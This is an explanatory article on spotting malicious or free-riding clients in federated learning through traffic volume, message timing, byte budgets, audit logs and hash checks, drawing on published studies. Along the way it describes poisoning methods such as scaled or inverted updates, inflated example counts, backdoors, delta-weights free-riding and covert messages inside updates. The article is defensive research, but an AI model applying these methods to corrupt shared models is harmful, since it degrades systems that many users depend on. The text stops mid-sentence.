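# Client communication and network traffic as evidence of malicious participation in federated learning

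## What does a client send in federated learning, and who can observe it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many participants, called clients, who keep their data to themselves. A server sends the model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is either the new parameters or the change in them. The server then combines the updates. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and gave its standard algorithm. Google later used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android phones, and Apple's own system led to speech-recognition models for Siri (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

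The server never sees the training data, so a malicious client can corrupt the shared model from inside. The server can judge a client by the numbers in its update, or by how many bytes it sends, when, from which address and how regularly. These communication signals are easy to collect, and some remain visible under privacy protections that hide the updates. Their basic weakness is that a malicious client can send a corrupted update exactly as an honest client sends a normal one.

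### Phones, organisations and peers

How much an observer can learn about a client depends partly on how often the client takes part. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the server samples some clients from a large population of phones or sensors for each round, so any one device takes part rarely. In the cross-silo setting, a few organisations are available in every round. Hospitals have trained on medical records in this way, and banks on fraud data. The server can compare a hospital's later behaviour with its record from earlier rounds, but it has almost no such record for a phone that takes part twice in a month.

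Decentralised federated learning has no central server. Peers send their models directly to one another, and each combines the models it receives with its own. *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS*, from the documentation of P2PFL, a software library for decentralised federated learning, describes every node as both client and server. Each peer can therefore observe its neighbours, though it may know nothing about the rest of the network.

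### One round of training

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran a training round on a population of about ten million daily active phones. A phone that is idle, charging and on an unmetered network contacts the server and opens a two-way connection. Tens of thousands may do so in the same time window. The server picks a few hundred and sends the rest a time to try again. It sends each chosen phone the current model parameters and a plan for the computation. The phone trains the model on its stored examples and sends back an update and some metrics. The server adds up the updates as they arrive and ignores phones that miss the deadline. If too few report in time, it abandons the round.

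The server also suggests when each phone should reconnect, to spread the load or to gather enough phones at once. These suggestions therefore account for much of a phone's timing pattern.

The training and combining steps follow federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues. In round $t$, client $k$ starts from the shared parameters $w_t$ and splits its $n_k$ examples into batches. For each batch $b$ it takes a small step that reduces the model's error:

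$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of error, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With batches of size $B$ and $E$ passes over the data, the client takes about $E n_k / B$ steps and arrives at its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages the versions it receives from the set of clients $S_t$ that reported:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

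Clients with more data get more weight. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. But the server relies on each client to report its number of examples, $n_k$, and *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) presents an attack that exploits this. If the client with 100 examples claims to have 9,100, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91.

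A client can also steer the average without lying about its data. Write $\delta_u$ for the update of client $u$ and $\alpha_u$ for its weight. A malicious client $m$ that wants the combined update to equal some vector $T$ sends

$$\delta_m = \frac{1}{\alpha_m}\Big(T - \sum_{u \neq m} \alpha_u \delta_u\Big)$$

and the other clients' contributions cancel. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) takes this result from Blanchard and colleagues (2017) and adds the obvious difficulty, which is that the attacker does not normally know the other updates. It can estimate their sum from the previous round by taking its own update away from the change in the global model. The factor $1/\alpha_m$ matters for detection: a client with a weight of 0.01 has to send something on the order of a hundred times larger than the change it wants.

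Some production systems no longer work in rounds with the phones. Meta's Papaya lets devices compute and upload independently, with no common deadline. Daly and colleagues report that in Google's newer system for its Android keyboard, Gboard, phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. The training loop then runs entirely on the server side, inside trusted execution environments (sealed areas of a processor whose code outsiders can verify). A phone in this system has no per-round timing to observe, and it cannot tamper with an update because it does not compute one, though it could still upload bad data.

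### Three ways to corrupt the model

In data poisoning, the client alters its training data and then trains as instructed. A bank in a fraud-detection federation might relabel some fraudulent transactions as legitimate. In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself, for instance by training honestly and then multiplying the change by minus ten, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest training. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, a keyboard model might work normally except that it suggests an insult after a competitor's name. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the data or the update.

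All three produce the same kind of message. The model fixes the number of parameters, so a poisoned update has the same length as an honest one unless the clients compress their updates. It also goes over the same connection.

### Checking the updates themselves

Most defences therefore examine the numerical values in the updates. If $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, the server can compute its distance from another client's update, $\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$, or the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 when they point in similar directions and near −1 when they point in opposite directions. It can measure the norm $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert$, the overall size of the change, and scale down any update whose norm exceeds a cap. It can also apply the update to a copy of the model and measure the loss on its own validation data.

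Which updates count as suspicious depends on the attack the designer had in mind. Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, favours updates that lie close to others. *Defending Federated Learning from Collaborative Poisoning Attacks* (Anastasiadis and Refanidis, 2025) does nearly the reverse. It records which clients' final-layer updates stay closest together over many rounds and flags groups that are too similar, on the theory that coordinated attackers synchronise. Defences also differ on the norm of an update. Capping norms guards against large updates, whereas *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) treats small gradients as a possible sign of manipulation and gives large ones more trust.

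SecureFed combines an outlier score, validation loss and gradient size. It was tested in a simulation of 20 clients training for three rounds on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. When 48% of the clients flipped labels, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 95.49% to 84.42%, compared with 92.50% under SecureFed. With 30% malicious clients, the difference was slight (92.71% against 93.11%). The simulation was small and gave every client data from the same distribution, so it did not test the hardest case for the method, in which clients' data differ.

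Real clients hold non-IID data, meaning that its distribution differs between clients. McMahan and colleagues note that if examples were assigned to clients at random, a client's local loss $F_k$ would equal the overall loss $f$ on average, but that otherwise $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. A client that honestly reduces its own loss may therefore send an update that points well away from the rest, as would a phone whose owner types in a minority language or a children's hospital among general ones. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) warn in *FLARE*, which describes a reputation system unrelated to NVIDIA's software of the same name, that robust aggregation can penalise such clients. They also built an attack that blends an honest gradient with synthetic noise and a small, persistent drift, so that no single round looks odd. A stricter threshold for flagging updates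 catches more careless attackers but also more unusual honest clients, and it may still miss an attacker who imitates honest clients.

### When the server sees only the sum

Updates can leak information about the data used to compute them. Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each message looks like noise, but the random number cancels out when the server adds the messages.

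The protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues describe uses four exchanges within the reporting phase so that it can tolerate phones dropping out partway through. In the first two, the phones set up shared secrets, and any phone that drops out is excluded from the total. In the third, the phones upload masked updates and the server sums them. In the last, enough of the remaining phones reveal the secrets that the server needs to unmask the total. The server's workload grows with the square of the number of phones, which at that time limited a group to hundreds, so larger rounds split the phones into groups, each with a minimum size. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a later version handles thousands of clients per round and models with millions of parameters, and Google has used it to train Gboard language models.

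Secure aggregation makes detection harder because the server no longer has $\Delta_i$, which is needed to compute distance, direction, norm and validation loss for each client. The server can test the sum, but a bad sum does not identify the client responsible. Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between privacy and detection, and cite ELSA, a design that splits trust between two servers that do not collude, as one attempt to keep both. Under ordinary secure aggregation, the server still exchanges messages with each device, so it can record which devices took part and when each message arrived.

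### Three places to watch from

Federated learning systems normally encrypt messages in transit. Google's 2019 system encrypted all network traffic even without secure aggregation. Software frameworks for building federations also support encryption. OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview* specifies mutual TLS, which encrypts the connection and makes both sides present certificates. NVIDIA makes mutual TLS the default for secure deployments of its FLARE framework, and Flower recommends TLS but allows unencrypted connections for local testing. TLS protects a message only in transit, because the server decrypts it on arrival.

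| Observation point | What it sees despite TLS | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Server application | Client identity, source address, message sizes and arrival times; also the update, unless secure aggregation masks it | The training data, and what the client did before replying |
| Router or wireless access point | Addresses, ports, packet sizes and times for the traffic that crosses it | The content of every message |
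| Client machine | Data, model, update and local activity, all before encryption | Other clients' updates and traffic |

How well the server can identify a client depends on the deployment. In a cross-silo federation, a certificate ties each connection to a known organisation. Google did not authenticate phones by user because it wanted them to take part anonymously. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the averaging algorithm does not need the source of an update, so clients could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. Doing so would remove the source address as evidence.

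In the threat model that Severi and colleagues consider realistic, a network observer can infer which clients take part in each round but not what they send. The observer may see only some of the clients. A compromised router can give access to many clients' traffic at once, while someone who attacks the wireless link has to be nearby.

Traffic from Flower and OpenFL is fairly easy to identify because the client opens every connection to the server, on a port that the operator knows in advance. OpenFL clients poll the server at a fixed interval and open a new TLS connection for each request. Regular small messages from an OpenFL client are therefore normal behavior for the software and are not evidence of whether the client is honest.

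An observer can see the most on the client machine, but an attacker may own that machine. In 2019, Google addressed this with remote attestation, in which Android checks that a genuine device is running the genuine application. Bonawitz and colleagues claimed that this gives only some protection against poisoning through compromised phones, and they did not address content farms that feed bad data to uncompromised phones. OpenFL can go further by using secure enclaves on the clients, which let the server validate the code that ran before it accepts an update.

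### Measurements and self-reports

A server log can mix the server's own measurements with values reported by the client, which deserve less trust. The server measures when a message arrived, how many bytes it contained, which address it came from and whether the certificate was valid. A malicious client can influence these measurements by waiting or adding padding, but it has to change its network behavior to do so. The client reports the number of training examples, the local loss and accuracy, the training time and the memory used, and it can falsify any of these by sending a different number.

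The server can measure a client's response time, which is the interval between sending the model and receiving the update. This interval includes the download, training, upload and any idle waiting, so it sets an upper limit on training time but no lower limit. Measuring the travel time of a single message usually also depends on the sender's clock, in which case the sender can distort the result.

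### What the systems record

In Google's 2019 system, phones reported their state when training started, how long training ran, how much memory it used, any errors, and the phone model. They also logged an event for every stage of a round, and engineers charted the resulting sequences to diagnose faults. A failure during upload, after training had finished, suggested a network fault, while a failure just after loading the model suggested a fault in the model. The server recorded how many devices it accepted and rejected, how long each phase took, and how much data was uploaded and downloaded. The team used these records to keep the service healthy, and set alerts for substantial deviations. They aggregated the device logs and left out personally identifying information. Such records can show that something is wrong across the fleet, but they are poorly suited to showing that a particular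 phone is malicious.

The server combined the clients' updates in memory and wrote nothing about a round to permanent storage until it had the full aggregate, so nobody could later inspect a suspect's update. Apple's system, described in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), did store the results from each device. Apple accepted a somewhat larger attack surface because those results were small.

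Current frameworks can record more about each client, though often not by default. NVIDIA's *Diagnostic Commands* covers message sizes, travel times and request-response times, which operators can save with a timestamp for every value. The commands work only if the operator has turned on a diagnose mode. The documented record format has no dedicated column for the sending client, and the statistics a client collects stay on its machine unless someone fetches them. The audit log described in NVIDIA's *Auditing* is better for attribution. The server and client keep separate files of timestamped events, and an entry can include the identifier of the matching event on the other side. An investigator with both files can look for events that only one side recorded.

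FLARE can also time fetching a task, training, sending the result, aggregation and the whole round by pairing start and end events, as NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.metrics.job_metrics_collector* (2025) shows. Streaming these figures to the server is optional and off by default, and the training time a client streams is still self-reported. NVIDIA's *Monitoring* explains that operators can view job events, resource use and network statistics on live dashboards.

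Flower's audit log comes closest to a ready-made record of who contacted the server. According to Flower's *Configure Audit Logging*, each entry holds a timestamp, the client's node identifier and IP address, the action (such as pulling a message), the training run, and whether the action started, completed or failed. An operator could use these fields to reconstruct each client's message counts, the intervals between messages and any changes of IP address. The default entry has no byte count, so the operator would need another source for traffic volume. The feature is available only in Flower's enterprise edition.

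## What can the volume of a client's traffic reveal?

If a model has $d$ parameters and the client sends each one uncompressed as a 32-bit number, the update takes

$$S = 4d \text{ bytes}$$

because a 32-bit number occupies four bytes whatever its value. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, has 11,181,642 parameters when set up for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. An honest client therefore sends 44.7 MB. A client that trained on flipped labels sends 44.7 MB of different numbers, and so does a client that multiplied its update by ten. A client that skipped the training and filled the message with zeros would match them too.

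The unit matters when an operator compares figures from different tools. *Energy Minimization for Participatory Federated Learning in IoT Analyzed via Game Theory* (2025) puts this update at 44.73 MB, counting a megabyte as 1,000,000 bytes, while *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) puts it at 42.65 MB, counting a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. The gap of almost 5% is as large as some of the faults an operator would want to catch.

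Measurements agree with the formula. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection*, Digregorio, Cainazzo and colleagues (2025) sent updates for a car-security model over a working 5G network in Milan to a server in London. The updates averaged 372,893 bytes, with a standard deviation of 8 bytes and a difference of 36 bytes between the largest and the smallest. Publishing one took between 0.23 and 2.99 seconds. The experiment included no malicious clients, but the updates showed almost no variation in size that could reveal poisoning.

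### How compression and masking change the size

Many systems compress updates to save bandwidth. A popular method, Top-K, sends only the $K$ entries with the largest magnitude. For the largest 1% of ResNet-18's entries, with four bytes for each value and four for its position, the message takes

$$0.01 \times 11{,}181{,}642 \times 8 \approx 0.9 \text{ MB}$$

This size is also constant. The client sends the same number of entries regardless of which ones they are, so a poisoned update is again the same size as an honest one.

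Under a threshold rule, the client instead sends every entry whose magnitude reaches a fixed value $\lambda$, so the number of entries varies from round to round. Sahu, Dutta and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rethinking gradient sparsification as total error minimization* that this makes better use of a communication budget over a whole training run. In one experiment, 20 workers trained a 6,000-parameter model as fast as they did without compression while sending about 600 times less data.

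Under a threshold rule, some poisoning changes the message size. Suppose that the entries of an honest update follow a normal distribution and that $\lambda$ is set so that only the largest 1% by magnitude are sent. If an attacker multiplies the update by ten and keeps the same $\lambda$, about 80% of the entries pass, and the message grows from 0.9 MB to about 71 MB. Real updates are not normally distributed, so the growth would differ. But multiplying the update by minus one leaves every magnitude, and therefore the message size, unchanged. An attacker who controls the client can also send fewer entries.

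Entropy coding, which gives frequent values shorter codes, makes the size depend on content as well. *FedSZ* (Wilkins, Di and colleagues, 2023) compressed models with SZ2, a program that predicts each value from its neighbours, rounds the prediction error within a set tolerance and encodes the result. With a tolerance of 1%, SZ2 shrank the network AlexNet by a factor of 11.3, ResNet50 by 7.0 and MobileNet-V2 by 5.4. With a tolerance of 0.01%, the factor for AlexNet was 3.4. An honest client training AlexNet with the tolerance mistakenly set to 0.01% could therefore send more than three times as much data as clients using 1%. *FedSZ* compared models and settings, not clients, so it does not show how much the size would vary among honest clients training the same model.

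Secure aggregation removes this dependence on content by adding random numbers to each update. The masked entries are integers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, so each takes a fixed number of bits, and compression cannot shrink them because they look random. Each entry needs extra bits so that the sum does not overflow. If 1,000 clients each send 16-bit values, the sum needs 10 more bits, so a masked ResNet-18 update takes 26 bits per entry, or 36.3 MB. Every client in the group sends that amount, plus the messages that set up and recover the masks.

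### Compressed size as a sign of poisoning

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) tests compressed size as a poisoning signal, but it uses the size after the server recompresses each update, not the size a network monitor would see. The server decompresses every update, rescales each parameter by how much it varies across clients, and compresses the result with SZ2. It does this itself because a malicious client could lie about its own compression statistics. For each client, the server records two kinds of reconstruction error, the change in the update's direction, the change in the share of near-zero entries, and the compression ratio. Clients far from the majority on these measures get less weight in the average.

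The simulation had 25 clients, 9 of them malicious. Under the ALIE attack, which keeps each parameter within the ordinary spread of honest updates, the compression ratios of honest and malicious clients differed by 4.7 units, where a unit is the typical deviation from the median client in that round. The share of near-zero entries differed by much more, 21.5 units. With Top-K in place of SZ2, the compression ratio was "essentially uninformative", as expected given the fixed message size. Across three datasets and six attacks, the ratio accounted for an average of 13.5% of the separation between honest and malicious clients.

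So compressed size carries some information about poisoning, but it is a minor part of the method. Shome and Eiers do not report how well the ratio would work alone, so its false positive rate alone is unknown. A router cannot compute the ratio because the rescaling uses the values in all the clients' updates, and secure aggregation would hide those values from the server too. In the main experiments, every client's data came from the same distribution. When the data was more uneven across clients, separation under one attack fell from about 7.0 to 4.0, although the defence still held the attackers' combined weight to about 1%. All six attacks altered updates directly, so the experiments did not test flipped labels, and Shome and Eiers excluded backdoors. They know of no earlier robust method for compressed training that used the effects of compression in this way. Nobody appears to have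 tested whether the number of bytes a client sends over the network is, by itself, a sign of poisoning.

### Faults and attacks that do change the volume

Volume is more useful against misbehaviour that involves sending extra or different data. A second ResNet-18 upload in the same round adds another 44.7 MB, which is easy to detect. The client might be trying to have its update counted twice, or the upload might be a retry. *Supercharging Federated Learning with Flower and NVIDIA FLARE* (2024) explains that FLARE's messaging layer resends a request until it succeeds or times out. If the server can read the updates, it can check whether the two are identical, as they would be in a simple retry.

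A flood of messages can add little to a client's total bytes. *An Experiment Study on Federated LearningTestbed* (2021) found that control messages typically took 100 to 300 bytes. Ten thousand 300-byte messages total 3 MB, which is small compared with one ResNet-18 update, so a monitor should count messages as well as bytes. RepuNet, a system in which peers score one another, checks for flooding. Honest clients can also send many messages. In *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts* (2024), phones that finished early kept checking for the next model. On average, phones received more data than they sent, even though the model files were the same size in both directions.

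Using the wrong model or number format changes the payload by a predictable amount. A client that sends 16-bit numbers where the server expects 32-bit ones sends half as much, or 22.4 MB. A subtler mistake is leaving ResNet-18 with its original output layer for 1,000 classes, which has 513,000 parameters instead of the 5,130 needed for ten classes and increases the update to 46.8 MB. A server that opens this update would usually reject it because the layers do not match, so the byte count is more useful to someone who can see only the network. The link between size and model also helps eavesdroppers. *FLARE: A Wireless Side-Channel Fingerprinting Attack on Federated Learning* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used encrypted traffic to infer which kind of model a client was training.

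### A byte budget for one round

An operator can turn these expectations into a limit on what each client should send per round:

$$B = \frac{(1+h)\,S}{1-p} + c$$

Here $S$ is the size of the update, $h$ is the share added by packet headers, $p$ is the share of packets the operator expects the network to lose, and $c$ is the volume of control messages. Dividing by $1-p$ accounts for retransmission, since the client has to send each packet $1/(1-p)$ times on average if the network loses packets independently with probability $p$.

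Encryption hardly affects the budget. In *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning*, it added 32 bytes to each message. Headers add 3% to 4% to an ordinary Ethernet packet, which carries about 1,450 bytes of content. They were negligible in the 2021 testbed study, where a 330 KB model travelled in six TCP segments, but the capture shows the same address at both ends, so the segments probably never crossed a real network.

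If $h$ is 4%, $p$ is 10%, and $c$ is 0.3 MB (enough for a thousand 300-byte control messages), the upload budget for ResNet-18 is 52 MB. Downloads need a separate budget, which may have to allow for other large items besides the model. In Google's 2019 system, for example, the training plan was about as large as the model.

The table applies the upload budget to several clients. The middle column shows what a monitor beside the client would count, and the last column shows what the server's application would receive.

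| Client | Sent by the client | Update data received by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, good link | 46.8 MB | 44.7 MB |
| Flipped labels, or update multiplied by ten | 46.8 MB | 44.7 MB |
| Output layer for 1,000 classes left in place | 48.9 MB | 46.8 MB |
| Honest, 30% of packets lost | 66.8 MB | 44.7 MB |
| Honest, 50% of packets lost | 93.3 MB | 44.7 MB |
| Uploads twice, good link | 93.3 MB | 89.5 MB |

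The budget wrongly flags the honest client with a failing link. At 30% loss, this client exceeds the limit by more than a quarter, and at 50% it sends as much as a client that uploads twice. The budget also misses the client with the wrong output layer, which does have a fault, because the allowance for retransmission is larger than the error.

Losses on this scale are plausible. *Surviving the Edge* (Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues, 2026) gives typical packet loss as 10% to 30% in rural Africa, compared with under 1% globally. In its tests of the Flower framework on an emulated network, loss below 30% had no effect on training, because TCP resent the missing packets. Training time rose by 220% when loss was between 30% and 50%, and training failed beyond 50%. A rural client could therefore exceed a 52 MB budget in round after round while contributing good updates. The figures in the table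 are estimates, because the study measured time and accuracy rather than bytes, and its updates were much smaller than ResNet-18's. Real losses also come in bursts, and a connection that breaks partway may force the client to restart the upload.

Raising the allowance to 50% would let the honest client pass, but the limit would be 93.3 MB, so a second upload would pass too. Counting the update data and the retransmissions separately works better. The server's application discards duplicate packets before it counts, so when updates are uncompressed it can require an upload to be within a few bytes of 44.7 MB. That check catches the wrong output layer and the second upload, but passes the honest client with the failing link. A router can make a similar check without decrypting anything, because TCP numbers the bytes it sends and TLS leaves those numbers readable. The router can therefore count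 each byte once, however often the client resends it. An eavesdropper on encrypted Wi-Fi cannot read the numbers and can only use the raw total.

If compression depends on content, the server can't know the exact size of an update in advance, so the strict check is impossible. The server can still compare the size of each client's update with that client's past updates and with other clients' updates in the same round. The tolerance for these comparisons would have to come from honest runs with realistic non-IID data, because uneven data can change how well an update compresses.

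### Traffic that the protocol does not explain

A malicious client, or malware on an honest one, may also send data somewhere other than the server. Total volume is a poor guide to this because federated learning moves so much data. In the 2021 testbed, a single client held a 10.28 MB dataset and sent about 3.3 GB during training. Copying out the entire dataset would have raised the client's outbound traffic by 0.3%. Under the ResNet-18 budget, a client on a good link has about 5 MB to spare in every round, so it could send out a dataset of that size in about two rounds without exceeding the limit.

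The destination of a client's traffic is a much clearer signal than its volume. A machine used only for federated learning should contact the federated learning server and a few other services, such as those for software updates and time synchronisation. A 10 MB transfer to any other address needs an explanation, even if the client's total traffic is normal. This check is less reliable on a phone or a hospital workstation, where many legitimate programs send data elsewhere. Only someone monitoring the client machine or its router can make the check, because this traffic never reaches the federated learning server.

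Unexplained traffic can also arrive at the client, and one study used it to predict poisoning. Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack*, assume that an attacker has to send traffic to a device to take it over. Their system examines each device's traffic, predicts whether the device will send a poisoned update, and leaves likely victims out of the next round. They simulated ten devices in moving vehicles and replayed traffic from a recorded botnet attack to two to four of them. The recording had 78 features, including packet counts and durations, so the detector had much more information than volume alone.

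The most balanced detector was 77% accurate, raised false alarms on 24% of benign traffic and missed 27% of attacks. Another version was 88% accurate but missed 88% of attacks. The full system did better than these figures suggest. Against one attack, it excluded 92% to 96% of poisoned updates and raised the model's accuracy from 5% with no defence to 88%, compared with 92% when there was no attack. But the system also used devices' connection quality and speed to learn which ones to include, and the experiments do not separate the effect of this from that of the traffic prediction. The approach depends on detecting traffic from the takeover of a device. There is no such traffic to find if the device's owner is the attacker, or if the malware arrived before monitoring began.

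Information can also leave through the federation itself. Liang and Wang (2023) showed in *Covert Communication Based on the Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* that two clients can pass messages inside updates of ordinary size, so counting bytes cannot detect the messages.

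## What can timing and missed rounds reveal?

A client that skips training can still send an update of the right size, but it may send it too soon. To notice this, the server has to know how long an honest client needs. The response time of client $k$ is roughly

$$T_k = \frac{S}{r_d} + C + E\,n_k\,a_k + \frac{S}{r_u}$$

Here $S$ is the size of the model, $r_d$ and $r_u$ are the client's download and upload speeds, and $C$ is a fixed overhead for starting and stopping the job. The client makes $E$ passes over $n_k$ examples and spends time $a_k$ on each example in each pass. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (Hard, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially this formula, with download and upload combined, to simulate slow phones.

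The 44.7 MB ResNet-18 model is 358 megabits. A client that receives at 100 Mbit/s and sends at 20 Mbit/s downloads it in 3.6 seconds and uploads its update in 17.9 seconds. If training takes 25 seconds and the overhead is negligible, the reply arrives after about 46 seconds. A reply after 22 seconds would leave half a second for training, 2% of the expected training time.

### When a fast reply is evidence

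That conclusion is reliable only if the server knows the size of both messages, the maximum (not average) speed of the client's link, the fastest rate at which its hardware could process an example, and the number of examples. If the client's upload link can run at 100 Mbit/s, the two transfers take 7.2 seconds and leave 14.8 seconds for training. A processor 1.7 times as fast as expected would finish in that time. A small dataset also shortens training. If training on 1,000 examples takes 25 seconds, an honest client with 20 examples needs only half a second.

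The server can avoid guessing the link speed by timing the gap between the client's acknowledgement of the last byte of the model and the first byte of its update. This works if the client connects without a proxy. Hardware and dataset size are harder to establish because the server usually has to rely on what the client reports.

Response time offers a partial check on how many examples a client claims to have trained on. A client that holds 100 examples might claim 9,100 to gain weight in the average. Honest training on 9,100 examples would take 91 times as long as training on 100, so a quick reply contradicts the claim unless the hardware is extraordinarily fast. But the client can avoid this contradiction by waiting before it replies, so a slow reply doesn't show that it did the training.

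### How long real clients take

Hard and colleagues published response times from a production system in which phones trained a model to recognise a spoken keyword. The model had about 300,000 parameters, the message was 1.3 MB, and the median phone processed about 600 examples. They took the measurements during peak training hours.

| Percentile of phones | Upload | Training | Fixed overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
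| 50th | 5.1 s | 26 s | 24 s |
| 75th | 7.6 s | 86 s | 33 s |
| 95th | 9.6 s | 180 s | 36 s |
| 99th | 15 s | 270 s | 40 s |

Training took ten times as long at the 99th percentile as at the median. Differences in the amount of data explained part of that gap, but Hard and colleagues inferred that the time for a single training step also varied by a factor of 5 to 10. A typical honest phone would reply after 55 seconds. A phone that ran the normal start-up and shut-down but skipped training would reply after roughly 30 seconds, but so would an honest phone with very few examples.

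*PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's production system, which trained a language model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Training times varied even more there, spanning more than two orders of magnitude. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone's training.

When honest phones' response times vary this much, a minimum response time low enough to accept all of them will also accept most phones that did no training. The check suits a cross-silo federation better. A hospital's contract may specify its hardware and dataset size, and the server can compare its response times with those from earlier rounds. Even then, a new graphics card could shorten the hospital's training time, so the server's operator should ask about a sudden drop before treating it as cheating.

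### Free-riders

A free-rider wants the finished model, or a reward for taking part, without doing the training, but it still has to send something. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes free-riders that have no suitable data from those that have data but want to save computing power or keep the data private.

A free-rider does the least work by returning the global model unchanged. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) proves that this can succeed, and argues that defences built to find abnormal updates will miss it. But *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) treats a client that does no training as easy to catch by measuring the size of its update. The disagreement is mostly about which check the server runs, since returning the same model amounts to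 an update of zero, which passes a test for unusually large updates but fails a test for unusually small ones. The free-rider can get past the second test by adding random noise.

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced better fakes. In their "delta weights" attack, the free-rider subtracts the current global model from the previous one:

$$G_j = M_{j-1} - M_j$$

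A free-rider can fake an update by taking the difference between the last two global models it received. The result is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round, multiplied by the server's learning rate. It looks plausible because consecutive rounds usually change the model in similar ways. An improved version adds noise so that several free-riders do not send identical updates. Subtracting two models takes a fraction of a second, so a free-rider that replied immediately would stand out by its timing.

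Lin and colleagues looked for free-riders in the contents of the updates instead. They simulated 100 clients training a small network on handwritten digits. Their detector learned what typical updates look like and also measured how widely the values in each update were spread. It gave a single free-rider a higher anomaly score than any honest client, even when the free-rider added noise. When 20 free-riders added noise, no threshold completely separated their scores from those of honest clients. The study also assumed that a free-rider cheats in every round.

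An organisation might train honestly until its budget runs out and then start sending fake updates. Nakamura (2026) simulated this in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, using ten clients that all trained honestly for two rounds before one switched to fake updates. Each client also had to report how often each weight in the next-to-last layer of its model changed by more than the average during training. These reports were first used in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022), which compared them across clients. Nakamura's server also calculates the report a client would produce if it had copied the latest change in the global model, and looks for clients whose reports match.

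Nakamura tested the detector in 40 settings, covering five attacks on four datasets with data spread either evenly or unevenly across clients. The detector was scored with F1, which reaches 1 only if the detector catches every free-rider and flags no honest client. The average score was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.861 in the other. The 0.861 came mainly from one run in which an honest client's report happened to resemble the simulated fake. The older method scored zero in some settings, including two attacks that imitated the global model on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 images. Clients produce the reports themselves, so a free-rider can forge them, but the detector caught an attack that Nakamura built to do this. The detector needs access to each client's report, and the work it requires grows with the square of the number of clients, so it suits a group of organisations better than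 a large number of phones.

Neither detector uses response times. An operator could easily add them, but a free-rider that has a fake update ready in half a second can wait 25 seconds before sending it. Waiting uses almost no computing power, so the free-rider still avoids the computation of training. A timing check will therefore catch careless free-riders and software that fails before training, but miss anyone who expects the check.

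### Resending old parameters

A free-rider might also send the same parameters again in a later round. *BF-Meta* (Liu, Chen and Ngai, 2024) describes a check for this in a system for wearable devices. For each model it receives, the server computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the model changes. It compares the hash with the client's earlier hashes, which it keeps on a blockchain. A match puts the client on a blacklist and cuts its reputation score to zero. The server also tests each model's accuracy and investigates clients that score below the average.

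Liu and colleagues simulated 30 clients, of which 3% to 50% were "lazy", meaning they sent old parameters again. Half of the clients contributed to each round. In one comparison, their system's model was 12% more accurate than one trained with plain averaging, and plain averaging failed to converge when half of the clients were lazy. These results are for the whole system, including the accuracy test, so they do not show how much the hash check contributed.

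Matching hashes from two different rounds are strong evidence that a client is not training honestly, because an honest client starts each round from a different global model and will practically never produce exactly the same parameters twice. A match within one round may only be a retry, so the server should compare hashes across rounds. A client can easily avoid this check by slightly changing a single parameter, which produces a new hash. The check does not work under secure aggregation, because two masked copies of the same update look unrelated.

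### Poisoning takes the normal amount of time

A client that flips labels does so before training or while loading each example, then trains for as long as an honest client would. Multiplying a finished ResNet-18 update by ten takes about 11 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor completes in about 0.01 seconds. That is 0.04% of a 25-second training run and far smaller than the ordinary variation between rounds. A client that adds 5% more examples to plant a backdoor trains for about 1.25 seconds longer, but so does an honest client that has collected 5% more data.

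Some attacks involve more work, and Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, tested whether the extra time would expose them. The attacker in this case did not poison anything. It followed the protocol but also analysed the shared model to find out whether particular records were in other participants' data. The server sent every client a small calculation each round and timed the answer. It scored client $c$ by comparing its time $\lambda_c$ with the median $\tilde{\lambda}$ for the round:

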